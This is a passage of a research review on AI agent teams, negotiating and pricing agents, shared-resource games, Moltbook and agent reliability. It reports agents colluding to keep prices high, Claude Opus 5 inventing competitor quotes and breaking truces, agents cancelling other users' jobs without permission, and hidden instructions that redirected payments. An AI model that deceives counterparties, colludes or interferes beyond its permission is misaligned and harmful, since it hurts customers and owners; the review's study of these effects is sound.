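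Averaged over the five models, the team's safety score on the sepsis job was 24 points lower than the single agent's. Among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair, the gap was only four points. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on that job, though not proof, because the researchers only observed these behaviours and didn't assign them. Sonnet 4.6 also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgments, even though it had to quote evidence for each one. On the news job, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

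The researchers then changed the team in several ways. One change was to add a safety lead, a programmer who is responsible for the whole program's safety and can change any file. Another was to add a safety document, in which the coordinator states the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
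|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy, but it closed only about two-thirds of the gap on the news job, where the lead alone had almost no effect. The document seems to work differently from the lead, because it didn't make agents test more or find more problems. It probably made them more cautious within their own modules.

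Reviews by separate agents, other programmers or the coordinator did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole program. On the sepsis job, making every programmer responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a shared duty to the others.

In a third experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten requests, ranging from waste management at a car plant to getting around sanctions. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent, and the gap was smaller for most newer models. Adding an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the Opus 4.1 team's ethics score above the single agent's.

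### What a tenfold gain would change for teams

If a single agent's score on Finance Agent followed the average slope on METR's tasks, a tenfold gain would raise it from 35% to about 80%, well above the best team's 63%. For this work, an owner would do better to wait for the new model than to build a team.

Owners would probably then give teams harder work. If the 45% threshold is roughly right, a tenfold gain would move it to tasks that a single agent now completes about 10% of the time. Teams would stop being worthwhile on many of today's tasks and become useful on longer ones. Samway and colleagues' finding that the coordinator is important also fits Cotra's view that dividing up a long project is itself a long task. A coordinator with a longer time horizon could take on a bigger project and leave more of the exploring to cheap agents.

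AI agents have made most of a tenfold gain since the main comparison by Kim and colleagues. The best public models now have time horizons up to about 7.6 times as long as GPT-5's. Teams of GPT-5.6 agents still beat single agents on ProgramBench, so teams are still useful on large jobs even with better models.

The findings about team size are the hardest to extrapolate. Kim and colleagues warn that with more than three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning. Their runs averaged only 4,800 tokens, and the Finance Agent questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. After another tenfold gain, the tasks at the edge of an agent's ability would take a person up to 270 hours, and an owner could give every agent its own budget, as Zhan and colleagues did. But they tried 1,024 agents on only one program, and they had a working original to compare it against.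 Merging the work of so many agents would be much harder on a project where nobody can quickly check whether a piece is right.

The results give no reason to expect a tenfold gain to close the safety gap by itself. They cover only five models, all from Anthropic, so they can't establish a trend in the other direction either. Testing a single agent doesn't show how a team of the same agents will behave, and neither does testing the team on a different job. Anyone who had seen only the news results for Mythos Preview would have expected its sepsis team to be nearly as safe as a single agent.

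## Experiments with agents working for different owners

In most experiments so far, agents create more value between them when both sides have a better model. When only one side does, that side usually gets better terms at the other's expense. In the one trial where agents traded real people's belongings, the people with weaker agents didn't notice they were getting worse terms.

A tenfold improvement in agents could bring the first effect, a shared gain, or the second, an unequal gain, depending on whether everyone gets the new agents at the same time. Experiments also show two complications. Sellers' agents can all benefit by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. And when agents for different owners share a limited resource, they still use it less well than a single agent would.

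### Buying and selling

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market that they built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent has a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches for restaurants, asks their agents about prices and facilities, and pays for one of the orders they propose. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The benefit to a customer is

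benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the dish costs $11 on average, a customer who pays $10 at a suitable restaurant is $12 better off. One who pays $10 at a restaurant without live music is $10 worse off.

With a search tool that always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Qwen3-14b, a small open model, did badly with either kind of search, sometimes stopping before paying or buying from one business after another. Bansal and colleagues compared whole markets run on different models, so their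 results are evidence of a shared gain.

Newer models weren't better at everything. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o is the oldest of the three, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

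Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time in one test. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some tests. In a market like this, a restaurant could gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its prices.

Sonnet 4.5 did much better against dishonest businesses. Some restaurants' descriptions contained invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent, and Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. Hidden instructions often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. If owners in the same market had agents of different quality, those with weaker agents would be easier targets.

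### When one side has the stronger agent

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The product costs the seller $30 to make, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment determines how the two sides split it.

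When both agents ran on the same model, the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 98.9% of the possible profit, compared with 91.0% for older models. The older models also accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to reject one, while the strongest models never accepted one. This is good evidence of a shared gain, but the gain disappears if delay is costly, because the strongest models took more rounds to agree. After Liang and Xu subtracted a cost for each extra round, both groups kept about 65% of the possible profit.

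Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

If both sides start with GPT-5-mini and only the buyer upgrades to GPT-5.2, the buyer's share of the profit rises by about ten points. If only the seller upgrades, the buyer's share falls by about seven points. A buyer who then upgrades too recovers fewer than three of those points, which leaves its share four points lower than at the start. Total profit was almost the same for mixed and matching pairs, so nearly all of one side's gain was the other side's loss.

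A generally strong model can still be a poor negotiator. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. The agents' instructions mattered even more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay. In the GPT negotiations, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was more patient to about 67% when the buyer was more patient. An owner can tell an agent to be more patient than the owner is, which is close to Hadfield and Koh's idea of sending a stubborn negotiator. But in real negotiations, the other side wouldn't know what the agent had been told.

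*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better prices, both as buyers and as sellers, and that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The seller's model also matters more in Liang and Xu's table, where changing it moves the split by about 11 points on average, compared with about seven for the buyer's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses, so the experiment could only find unequal gains.

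Stronger models' advantage may not come from understanding the other side better. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted. But giving one agent this information directly didn't reliably get it a better deal.

### Whether the losing side notices

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings for a week (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and how hard they wanted to bargain. Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The volunteers' agents then posted offers, haggled and agreed on deals without checking with anyone. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers later met to exchange the goods.

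Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for comparison. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

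The price differences are an unequal gain, because if the buyer and the seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. The extra deals are harder to classify, since they would be a shared gain if Opus found trades that nobody would otherwise have made, but an unequal one if Opus agents just got to the good trades first.

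People with Haiku didn't seem to realise that they had done worse. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. Real customers would presumably find a weak agent even harder to spot, because they couldn't compare results from four markets as the volunteers could.

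In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so owners couldn't easily make up for a weaker agent this way. Instructions had a much larger effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations, but those instructions gave each agent an exact cost of delay instead of a general attitude. Anthropic's volunteers were colleagues trading small items, and some asked their agents to be nice. Companies would have more at stake and more reason to check their results.

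### High prices without an agreement

Bargaining experiments measure the outcome for both sides. In pricing experiments, the agents usually represent only the sellers, so a result that benefits all the owners can hurt everyone else.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, the agents chose prices and then saw each other's. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest cooperating. The agents couldn't communicate, yet prices ended up above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions, profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that lower prices sell more goods.

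The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid a price war. Each agent wrote itself a plan after every round, and when Fish and colleagues replaced a plan with one that warned against starting a price war, the agent set higher prices. In a 2026 update to the paper, they report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2, which is far more capable than GPT-4. The problem therefore persists with a better model, but we can't tell from this whether better models make it worse.

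*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) repeated the experiment with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies with as little reasoning as possible. Each seller earns a profit of 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. The table shows how much of this extra profit the sellers captured.

| Sellers' models | Share of extra profit | Average price |
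|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers, which ran on the small model GPT-5 nano, pushed prices so high that they lost too many customers. Buyers and sellers were both worse off than they would have been under competition. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, the stronger GPT models kept prices high and made money. More capable agents may therefore be better at finding the most profitable high price, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

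Using models from different companies doesn't reliably protect customers. A market with one seller using each model was nearly competitive, but Gemini and Claude together captured more extra profit than either did alone. Gemini pushed prices up in mixed markets but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it and took some of its customers.

How an owner sets up an agent can matter as much as the model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairs of identical, patient agents raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with GPT-5-mini. A simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. Sellers who profit from high prices have little reason to add that instruction, so a regulator or the model's developer might have to require it.

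Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, varied what agents saw and how often they acted. Agents that set a price every round, after seeing their rivals' past prices, could keep prices high even when all the firms sold the same product. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. The study also found that language model agents earned more than older pricing algorithms by undercutting them while the algorithms were still learning. This advantage mostly disappeared against algorithms that also used rivals' prices.

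More recent models have competed in a version of Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 made the most money, with an average final balance of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also joined or proposed price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

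Broken truces can benefit customers by lowering prices. But Opus 5 also invented quotes from competitors when it negotiated with suppliers, so its owner gained partly through deception. The test covered only three models, so it can't show whether more capable agents generally behave this way.

### Sharing a limited resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents harvest a shared resource, such as fish in a lake. Five agents run on the same model, and each aims to harvest as much as it can over the whole game. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives the numerical rules. The lake holds at most 100 units, and whatever remains after each round's harvest doubles. The game ends after 12 rounds, or earlier if fewer than five units remain.

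If all five agents take ten units each, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the lake recovers fully every time and the agents harvest 600 units over 12 rounds. If each takes 11 instead, the lake regrows only to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents empty it in the fourth round after harvesting 195 units in total. A little restraint therefore benefits every agent greatly, provided that the others show it too.

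In 2024, only the strongest models ever kept the resource going, and the best had a survival rate below 54%. Talking to each other between rounds was important to their success. Later studies didn't find that results improved steadily with better models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models on a similar problem. Some, including o4-mini, ran the resource down sooner than GPT-4o and o3 did, even though they answered several kinds of question about it almost perfectly and could identify the right amount to take.

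*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason before they answer can be less cooperative in games where each player decides how much to contribute to a common good. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of o3 agents achieved 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Across eight models, general ability and group performance were almost uncorrelated, but that sample is too small to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

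*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a group of agents with one agent acting for everyone, which GovSim doesn't do. It uses 77 scenarios across four settings: researchers sharing a budget for overnight computing jobs, programmers sharing the machines that check their code before a release, urgent patients needing appointments at a fully booked clinic, and a group of people ordering a meal or booking a trip together. The separate agents could message one another.

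The table gives the results for the first three settings. For computing jobs and code releases, the scores are shares of the best possible value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
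| Computing jobs | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

Separate agents did better with Opus 5 than with the weaker Sonnet 5 in all three settings in the table. But in two of the three, the gap between separate agents and a single agent was larger for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol had an even larger gap when patients' details reached the clinic in pieces, succeeding with 92.6% of patients as a single agent and 56.9% as separate agents. These results are compatible with the original GovSim finding. Better models may share a resource better than weaker ones, yet still fall well short of what one agent could do for the same people.

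When the number of users sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in teams with a common goal. In group bookings, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the special request, but received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

A good result for the group can also hide losses for individual owners. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores, but the owners of the cancelled jobs might reasonably prefer a lower total without it.

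Changing the rules often helped more than changing the model. At the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of separate agents to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, above the single agent's original scores. In group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with software that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in a rerun without the software. These remedies need someone who can set rules for every owner's agent, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that an open network may have no such person.

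A rule may also work only with capable agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Agents running on the same model can easily all make the same choice, so the researchers gave each agent a different number to help them choose differently. This raised the average number of jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 for Sol and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Gemini, but Haiku agents made the same choice whatever number they had.

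### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies reports its results by time horizon, so they can't show how much a tenfold gain would be worth to an owner. Most also test short decisions, such as naming a price or accepting an offer. An agent that could do weeks of work might investigate a supplier, find alternatives and collect evidence before making its first offer. Its advantage over a weaker agent could then be larger than in these experiments.

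Real owners can also react to bad results. The agents in the Magentic Marketplace don't learn from past orders, but a real customer could avoid a restaurant after one bad meal. Owners might pay someone to audit their agents, refuse to deal with a cheat or take a price-fixing seller to court. They can only do this if they notice the problem, and Anthropic's volunteers mostly didn't.

The experiments also don't show what happens as a better model spreads. Anthropic gave Opus to about half the people in its mixed markets, but didn't test markets where one in ten or nine in ten had it. Testing those shares with the same people and goods would show how much the first owners gain, how much the last ones lose by waiting, and whether everyone is better off once they all have it.

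## Agent networks already in use

The best-documented open agent network so far is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About 124,000 agents were active in its busiest week, in early 2026, but fewer than a tenth as many were active by October. They posted a lot but seldom replied to one another. For other networks, the public figures mostly count downloads, member organisations or computer chips, which don't show how much agents interact.

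### Protocols and payments

The Model Context Protocol links agents to tools, and Agent2Agent links them to each other. Newer systems, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Coinbase's x402, let agents make payments. The organisations behind these four systems have published different kinds of figures.

| System | What the organisation behind it reported | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | More than 97 million software downloads a month | December 2025 |
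| Agent2Agent | More than 100 supporting companies | June 2025 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | More than 60 partner organisations | September 2025 |
| x402 | More than 100 million payments | December 2025 |

The download figure is the hardest to interpret because developers' automatic tests often download the same package on every run, so one project can account for thousands of downloads. Anthropic also counted more than 10,000 active public servers, each offering tools or data that agents can use. Neither figure measures the number of agents, and an agent that reads a database through the protocol isn't interacting with another agent.

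The figures for Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol count organisations that have announced support. A company can do that before any of its agents has sent a message or spent any money.

x402 comes closest to measured use, because every payment is a completed transaction. But the total includes payments by apps and ordinary programs, and a single program can make thousands of tiny ones. We can't tell from it how many agents paid, or how often another agent received the money.

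Some claims about agents trading with each other are based on older technology. Chavez and Le Gouvello point out in *The Agent-to-Agent economy is already here* that algorithms execute 70% of US stock trades and place billions of online adverts a day. These programs show that software can trade with software on a huge scale. But most follow narrow rules in markets built for the purpose, so they are poor evidence that language model agents already buy and sell for their owners.

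### How many agents used Moltbook

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook in late January 2026. It works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free scaffold for personal assistants. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that the agents also do work elsewhere, such as writing code or assisting their owners.

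The number of agents depends heavily on what one counts.

| Count | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts, according to the site | 1.5 million | Around 1 February |
| Registered accounts, according to the site | 2.9 million | June |
| Accounts with a verified human owner, according to the site | 206,839 | June |
| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 | January to October |
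| Active agents in the busiest week | About 124,000 | Launch period |
| Human owners | About 17,000 | Around 1 February |

The last figure comes from *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a cloud security company that found the site's database open to the public and counted the owners in it. The owners had registered an average of 88 agents each. A simple program could have registered millions more, because the site set no limit.

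The two figures for active agents come from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which uses 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected up to 6 October. Only about 12% of the 1.5 million registered agents had ever written anything. By the end of that period, a few dozen new agents were becoming active each day.

Posting on Moltbook fell less than the number of agents did, from nearly 43,000 posts a day at the end of January to about 10,000 a day in October, so the agents that stayed were posting more often than the average agent had at the start. Programs that flood discussions with spam also distort the totals. De Marzo and colleagues found such flooding in only 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about half of all the comments in their data, so they excluded these posts from their analysis.

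### How much people steered the agents

Moltbook became famous in its first days for posts in which agents founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated whether agents had written such posts on their own.

Li used the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. An owner can also tell the agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. For each agent, Li calculated

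variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent whose posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours apart has a variation of about 0.1. One that posts three times within 20 minutes and then again two days later has a variation of about 1.4. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. By this measure, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were influenced by people and the rest were unclear.

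The 15.3% is probably too low. An agent that wakes exactly on schedule but posts on only half of its visits, at random, would have a variation of about 0.7, so Li's method would class it as unclear even if no human had intervened. To fall below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits. Random skipping of this kind can't push the variation above 1, so the 54.8% is better supported. But an agent could also post in bursts without human intervention, because some days' discussions suit its instructions better than others.

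Li checked the method using an outage that followed Moltbook's security breach. The site was offline for about 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as one would expect if irregular agents had more attentive owners. However, timing had almost no relation to whether an agent's posts looked promotional or to the kind of account its owner had, two other possible signs of human involvement.

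The percentages cover only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, out of nearly 56,000 in Li's data. Li also traced six viral stories to the agents that started them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. Four of the stories showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the site's own suggestions, and one was unclear. In the same two weeks, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other, until the site stepped in.

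Even a fully autonomous agent on Moltbook follows its owner's instructions about its personality and interests. The timing of its posts can show only whether the owner was also prompting it day to day.

### Whether the agents talked to each other

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examines whether agents conversed with each other in the site's first three and a half days. Half of all first comments arrived within 24 seconds of the post, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. When one agent replied to another, the second replied to the first at any point in only about 20% of cases, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Li reports a much larger gap, with autonomous agents returning contact at a rate 23 times lower than on human networks. Both studies found less reciprocation among agents than on the human networks used for comparison, but the size of the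 difference is uncertain.

Exact copies made up 34.1% of messages, and seven texts, several of them advertising cryptocurrencies, accounted for 16.1%.

Conversations in the longer record are only slightly deeper than those from launch week, which could have been unusual. De Marzo and colleagues examined discussions with 25 to 99 comments. The longest chain of replies typically had three comments, and chains rarely went beyond seven. In larger discussions, more agents answered the original post, but the chains stayed about the same length. The very largest discussions, which hold most of the site's comments, may differ, and the researchers couldn't be sure they had every comment in them.

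The agents' schedule may explain some of this. An agent that runs every few hours and comments on whatever is at the top of its feed will rarely return to an old conversation. Most agents also had no shared task that required them to reply to each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to the agents they interacted with, and that none gained lasting influence.

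Only 0.31% of the agents' 13.5 million votes were downvotes. A post with ten times as many comments as another had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit upvotes rise roughly in proportion to comments. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations for this difference, including the poster's standing, but didn't find the cause.

In other ways, the site resembled social networks used by people. A few posts received most of the attention, and ten-hour-old posts attracted new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of one-hour-old posts, much as on Twitter. De Marzo and colleagues think the same mechanisms of attention may shape both. But a feed that puts new and popular posts first could produce similar patterns with very simple agents, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the agents were socialising.

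### Security failures and sale

Schlicht said he had directed an AI to write all of Moltbook's code. Wiz found that the site's database let anyone read private messages and 35,000 email addresses, take over any agent's account and edit posts. Moltbook secured the database within hours of Wiz's first message, after several rounds of repairs.

A fault like this can do more damage on a network of agents than on a site for people. Agents may treat text they read as instructions, so an outsider who can edit a popular post could try to influence every agent that reads it. Li cites research that found hidden instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook's early content. Some agents had sent each other passwords for outside services in private messages, so a fault in one site exposed accounts on others.

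Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was a person. In February it added a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people can, but a person can pass the puzzle to a model.

Meta bought Moltbook in March (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), and the site was still running in October. Meta said the purchase would lead to new ways for agents to work for people and businesses, but its announcement isn't evidence that agents are being used this way.

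### Growth in the capacity to run agents

Another approach is to estimate how many agents the world's computers could run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The estimate combines sales figures for AI chips with an index of how fast each kind of chip runs agents.

Newer chips therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work for the same raw computing power. Memory is probably one reason. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, explains that long conversations strain the fast memory where a chip keeps its working data on earlier text. An agent on a long job needs much more of this memory than a chatbot answering one short question.

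The estimate measures how many agents the chips could run at once. Suppose a company owns 1,000 old chips that can each run ten agents, and buys 1,000 new ones that can each run 40. Its estimated capacity rises from 10,000 agents to 50,000 on the day it buys the new chips, even if it hasn't installed them yet. Companies also use the same chips to train models and run chatbots, which leaves fewer for agents.

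Few of the chips are likely to be idle, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. But token use doesn't show the number of agents either, since an agent uses more tokens on a longer job. Another Epoch AI measure is closer to real use. It tracks how much OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents at public prices, and in October that spending had recently been doubling about every month. The growth could come from more agents, longer jobs or more expensive models, and the measure covers only staff at one AI company.

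If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow tenfold in about 18 months. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. At METR's latest rate, time horizons are growing faster than capacity. Agents that take on longer jobs may use up much of the new capacity even if their number doesn't grow.

### A forecast of trillions of agents

*When Intelligence Overloads Infrastructure* (Refai-Ahmed, Tatipamula and colleagues, 2025) forecasts 2 to 5 trillion AI agents by 2036. The forecast starts from 50 to 100 billion agents in 2026, at least six for every person on Earth.

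The lower starting figure is 25 billion connected devices, a number from industry reports, multiplied by two agents per device. The paper cites a spring 2023 report on connected devices, an article on how companies adopt AI, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 for its claim that agents will outnumber devices by two to five times. The GPT-4 report describes a single model and has no count of agents, and the device report is too early to plausibly include a count of agents in 2026, so the two agents per device are best read as an assumption.

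The growth is an assumption too. For a year that is t years after 2026, the main formula is

agents = 25 billion × 1.05^t × 2 × 50^(t/10)

Refai-Ahmed and colleagues assume that the number of devices grows by 5% a year, to about 41 billion in 2036, and that the number of agents per device rises from two to 100. Together, these assumptions give 4.1 trillion agents. With ten agents per device in 2036, the total would be about 400 billion.

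Two other curves level off, both with an assumed ceiling of 5 trillion agents. The first starts from 50 billion agents and reaches about 1.8 trillion in 2036. The second uses the same growth rate and reaches about 0.8 trillion, but its formula as printed gives practically no agents in 2026, so it seems to contain a mistake.

The paper's traffic figures also conflict. At its assumed rate of 2 gigabytes of data per agent per day, 50 billion agents would use 100 exabytes (100 billion gigabytes) a day. But its estimate of the whole world's traffic in 2026 is at most one exabyte a day, enough for only 500 million such agents.

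Agents are hard to count partly because definitions vary. With a loose enough definition, there may already be billions. Refai-Ahmed and colleagues include chatbots and small background programs, so their forecast is of little use for estimating how many agents can work towards a goal over many steps. Even with Moltbook's complete list of accounts, counting registrations would have overstated the number of active agents about eightfold.

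### Private networks and changes of model

Researchers know a lot about Moltbook because anyone can read it. When a company's purchasing agent bargains with a supplier's agent, the two companies usually keep the record private. Agents in private networks may behave very differently, because an agent placing an order has a reason to wait for an answer and respond to it. Moltbook's short conversations are therefore a poor guide to how agents trade, and simulated markets remain better evidence.

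To find out what a tenfold gain does to a network, researchers would need to observe the same network before and after its agents switched to a better model, and few have had the chance. The closest case is Moltbook's history, since AI companies released much stronger models during those eight months. De Marzo and colleagues sampled posts from each month between February and August and found that comments on them tapered off at about the same pace in all seven months.

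Better models may not change how agents divide their attention, but the study doesn't separate agents by model, and many owners may have kept older, cheaper models. Most of the early agents had left by the summer, so the later samples come from a different and much smaller group. A marketplace or payment company could make this comparison better, because it sees both sides of each deal and could ask owners which model their agents use.

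## Models of how a tenfold gain would change agent networks

In simple models, a tenfold cut in agents' mistakes turns a chain of ten agents that usually fails into one that usually works. It can also stop an error from spreading through a network. Using ten times as many agents can cancel both benefits. Better agents help less with problems caused by their owners' conflicting interests, and may make some of them worse.

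The round numbers in these models are illustrations. Measured figures come with the name of the study that supplied them.

### Chains of work

Suppose ten agents work in sequence, each building on the previous agent's result, and each does its part correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chain succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If each agent is correct 99% of the time, the chain succeeds 90% of the time. The same calculation applies to the steps of a single agent's task.

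A tenfold gain in the time horizon would have roughly this effect. In the half-life model, an agent that completes a task 90% of the time would complete it 99% of the time after the gain. At the average slope on METR's tasks, it would complete the task 98.5% of the time, and the chain of ten would succeed 86% of the time. But owners might respond by building longer chains. A chain of 105 agents, each 99% reliable, succeeds 35% of the time, the same rate as the original chain of ten.

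Owners can also add checks. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for how reliable a step becomes when a checker examines it:

p′ = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r

Here p is the chance that the agent gets the step right, c is the share of mistakes the checker catches, and r is the share of caught mistakes that get repaired. f is the share of correct steps the checker wrongly flags, and b is the chance that a needless repair breaks a correct step. In tests of a business agent on spreadsheets, Dastidar measured a catch rate of about 20% and a repair rate of about 75%, and saw no damage from false alarms.

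| Chain of ten agents | Each step succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable, no checks | 90% | 35% |
| 90% reliable, Dastidar's measured checker | 91.5% | 41% |
| 90% reliable, checker that catches 80% of mistakes | 96% | 66% |
| 99% reliable, no checks | 99% | 90% |

The measured checker adds little because it misses four out of five mistakes. Its rates are also imprecise, since it rescued only six of 400 spreadsheets, and the data come from a company's test of its own product.

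A check helps only if it fixes more mistakes than it introduces, which means (1 − p) × c × r must be larger than p × f × b. When agents make a tenth as many mistakes, the checker has a tenth as many to catch but about as much correct work to spoil. A checker that improves the results of agents that are right 90% of the time can therefore worsen the results of agents that are right 99% of the time, unless its false alarms also become about ten times rarer.

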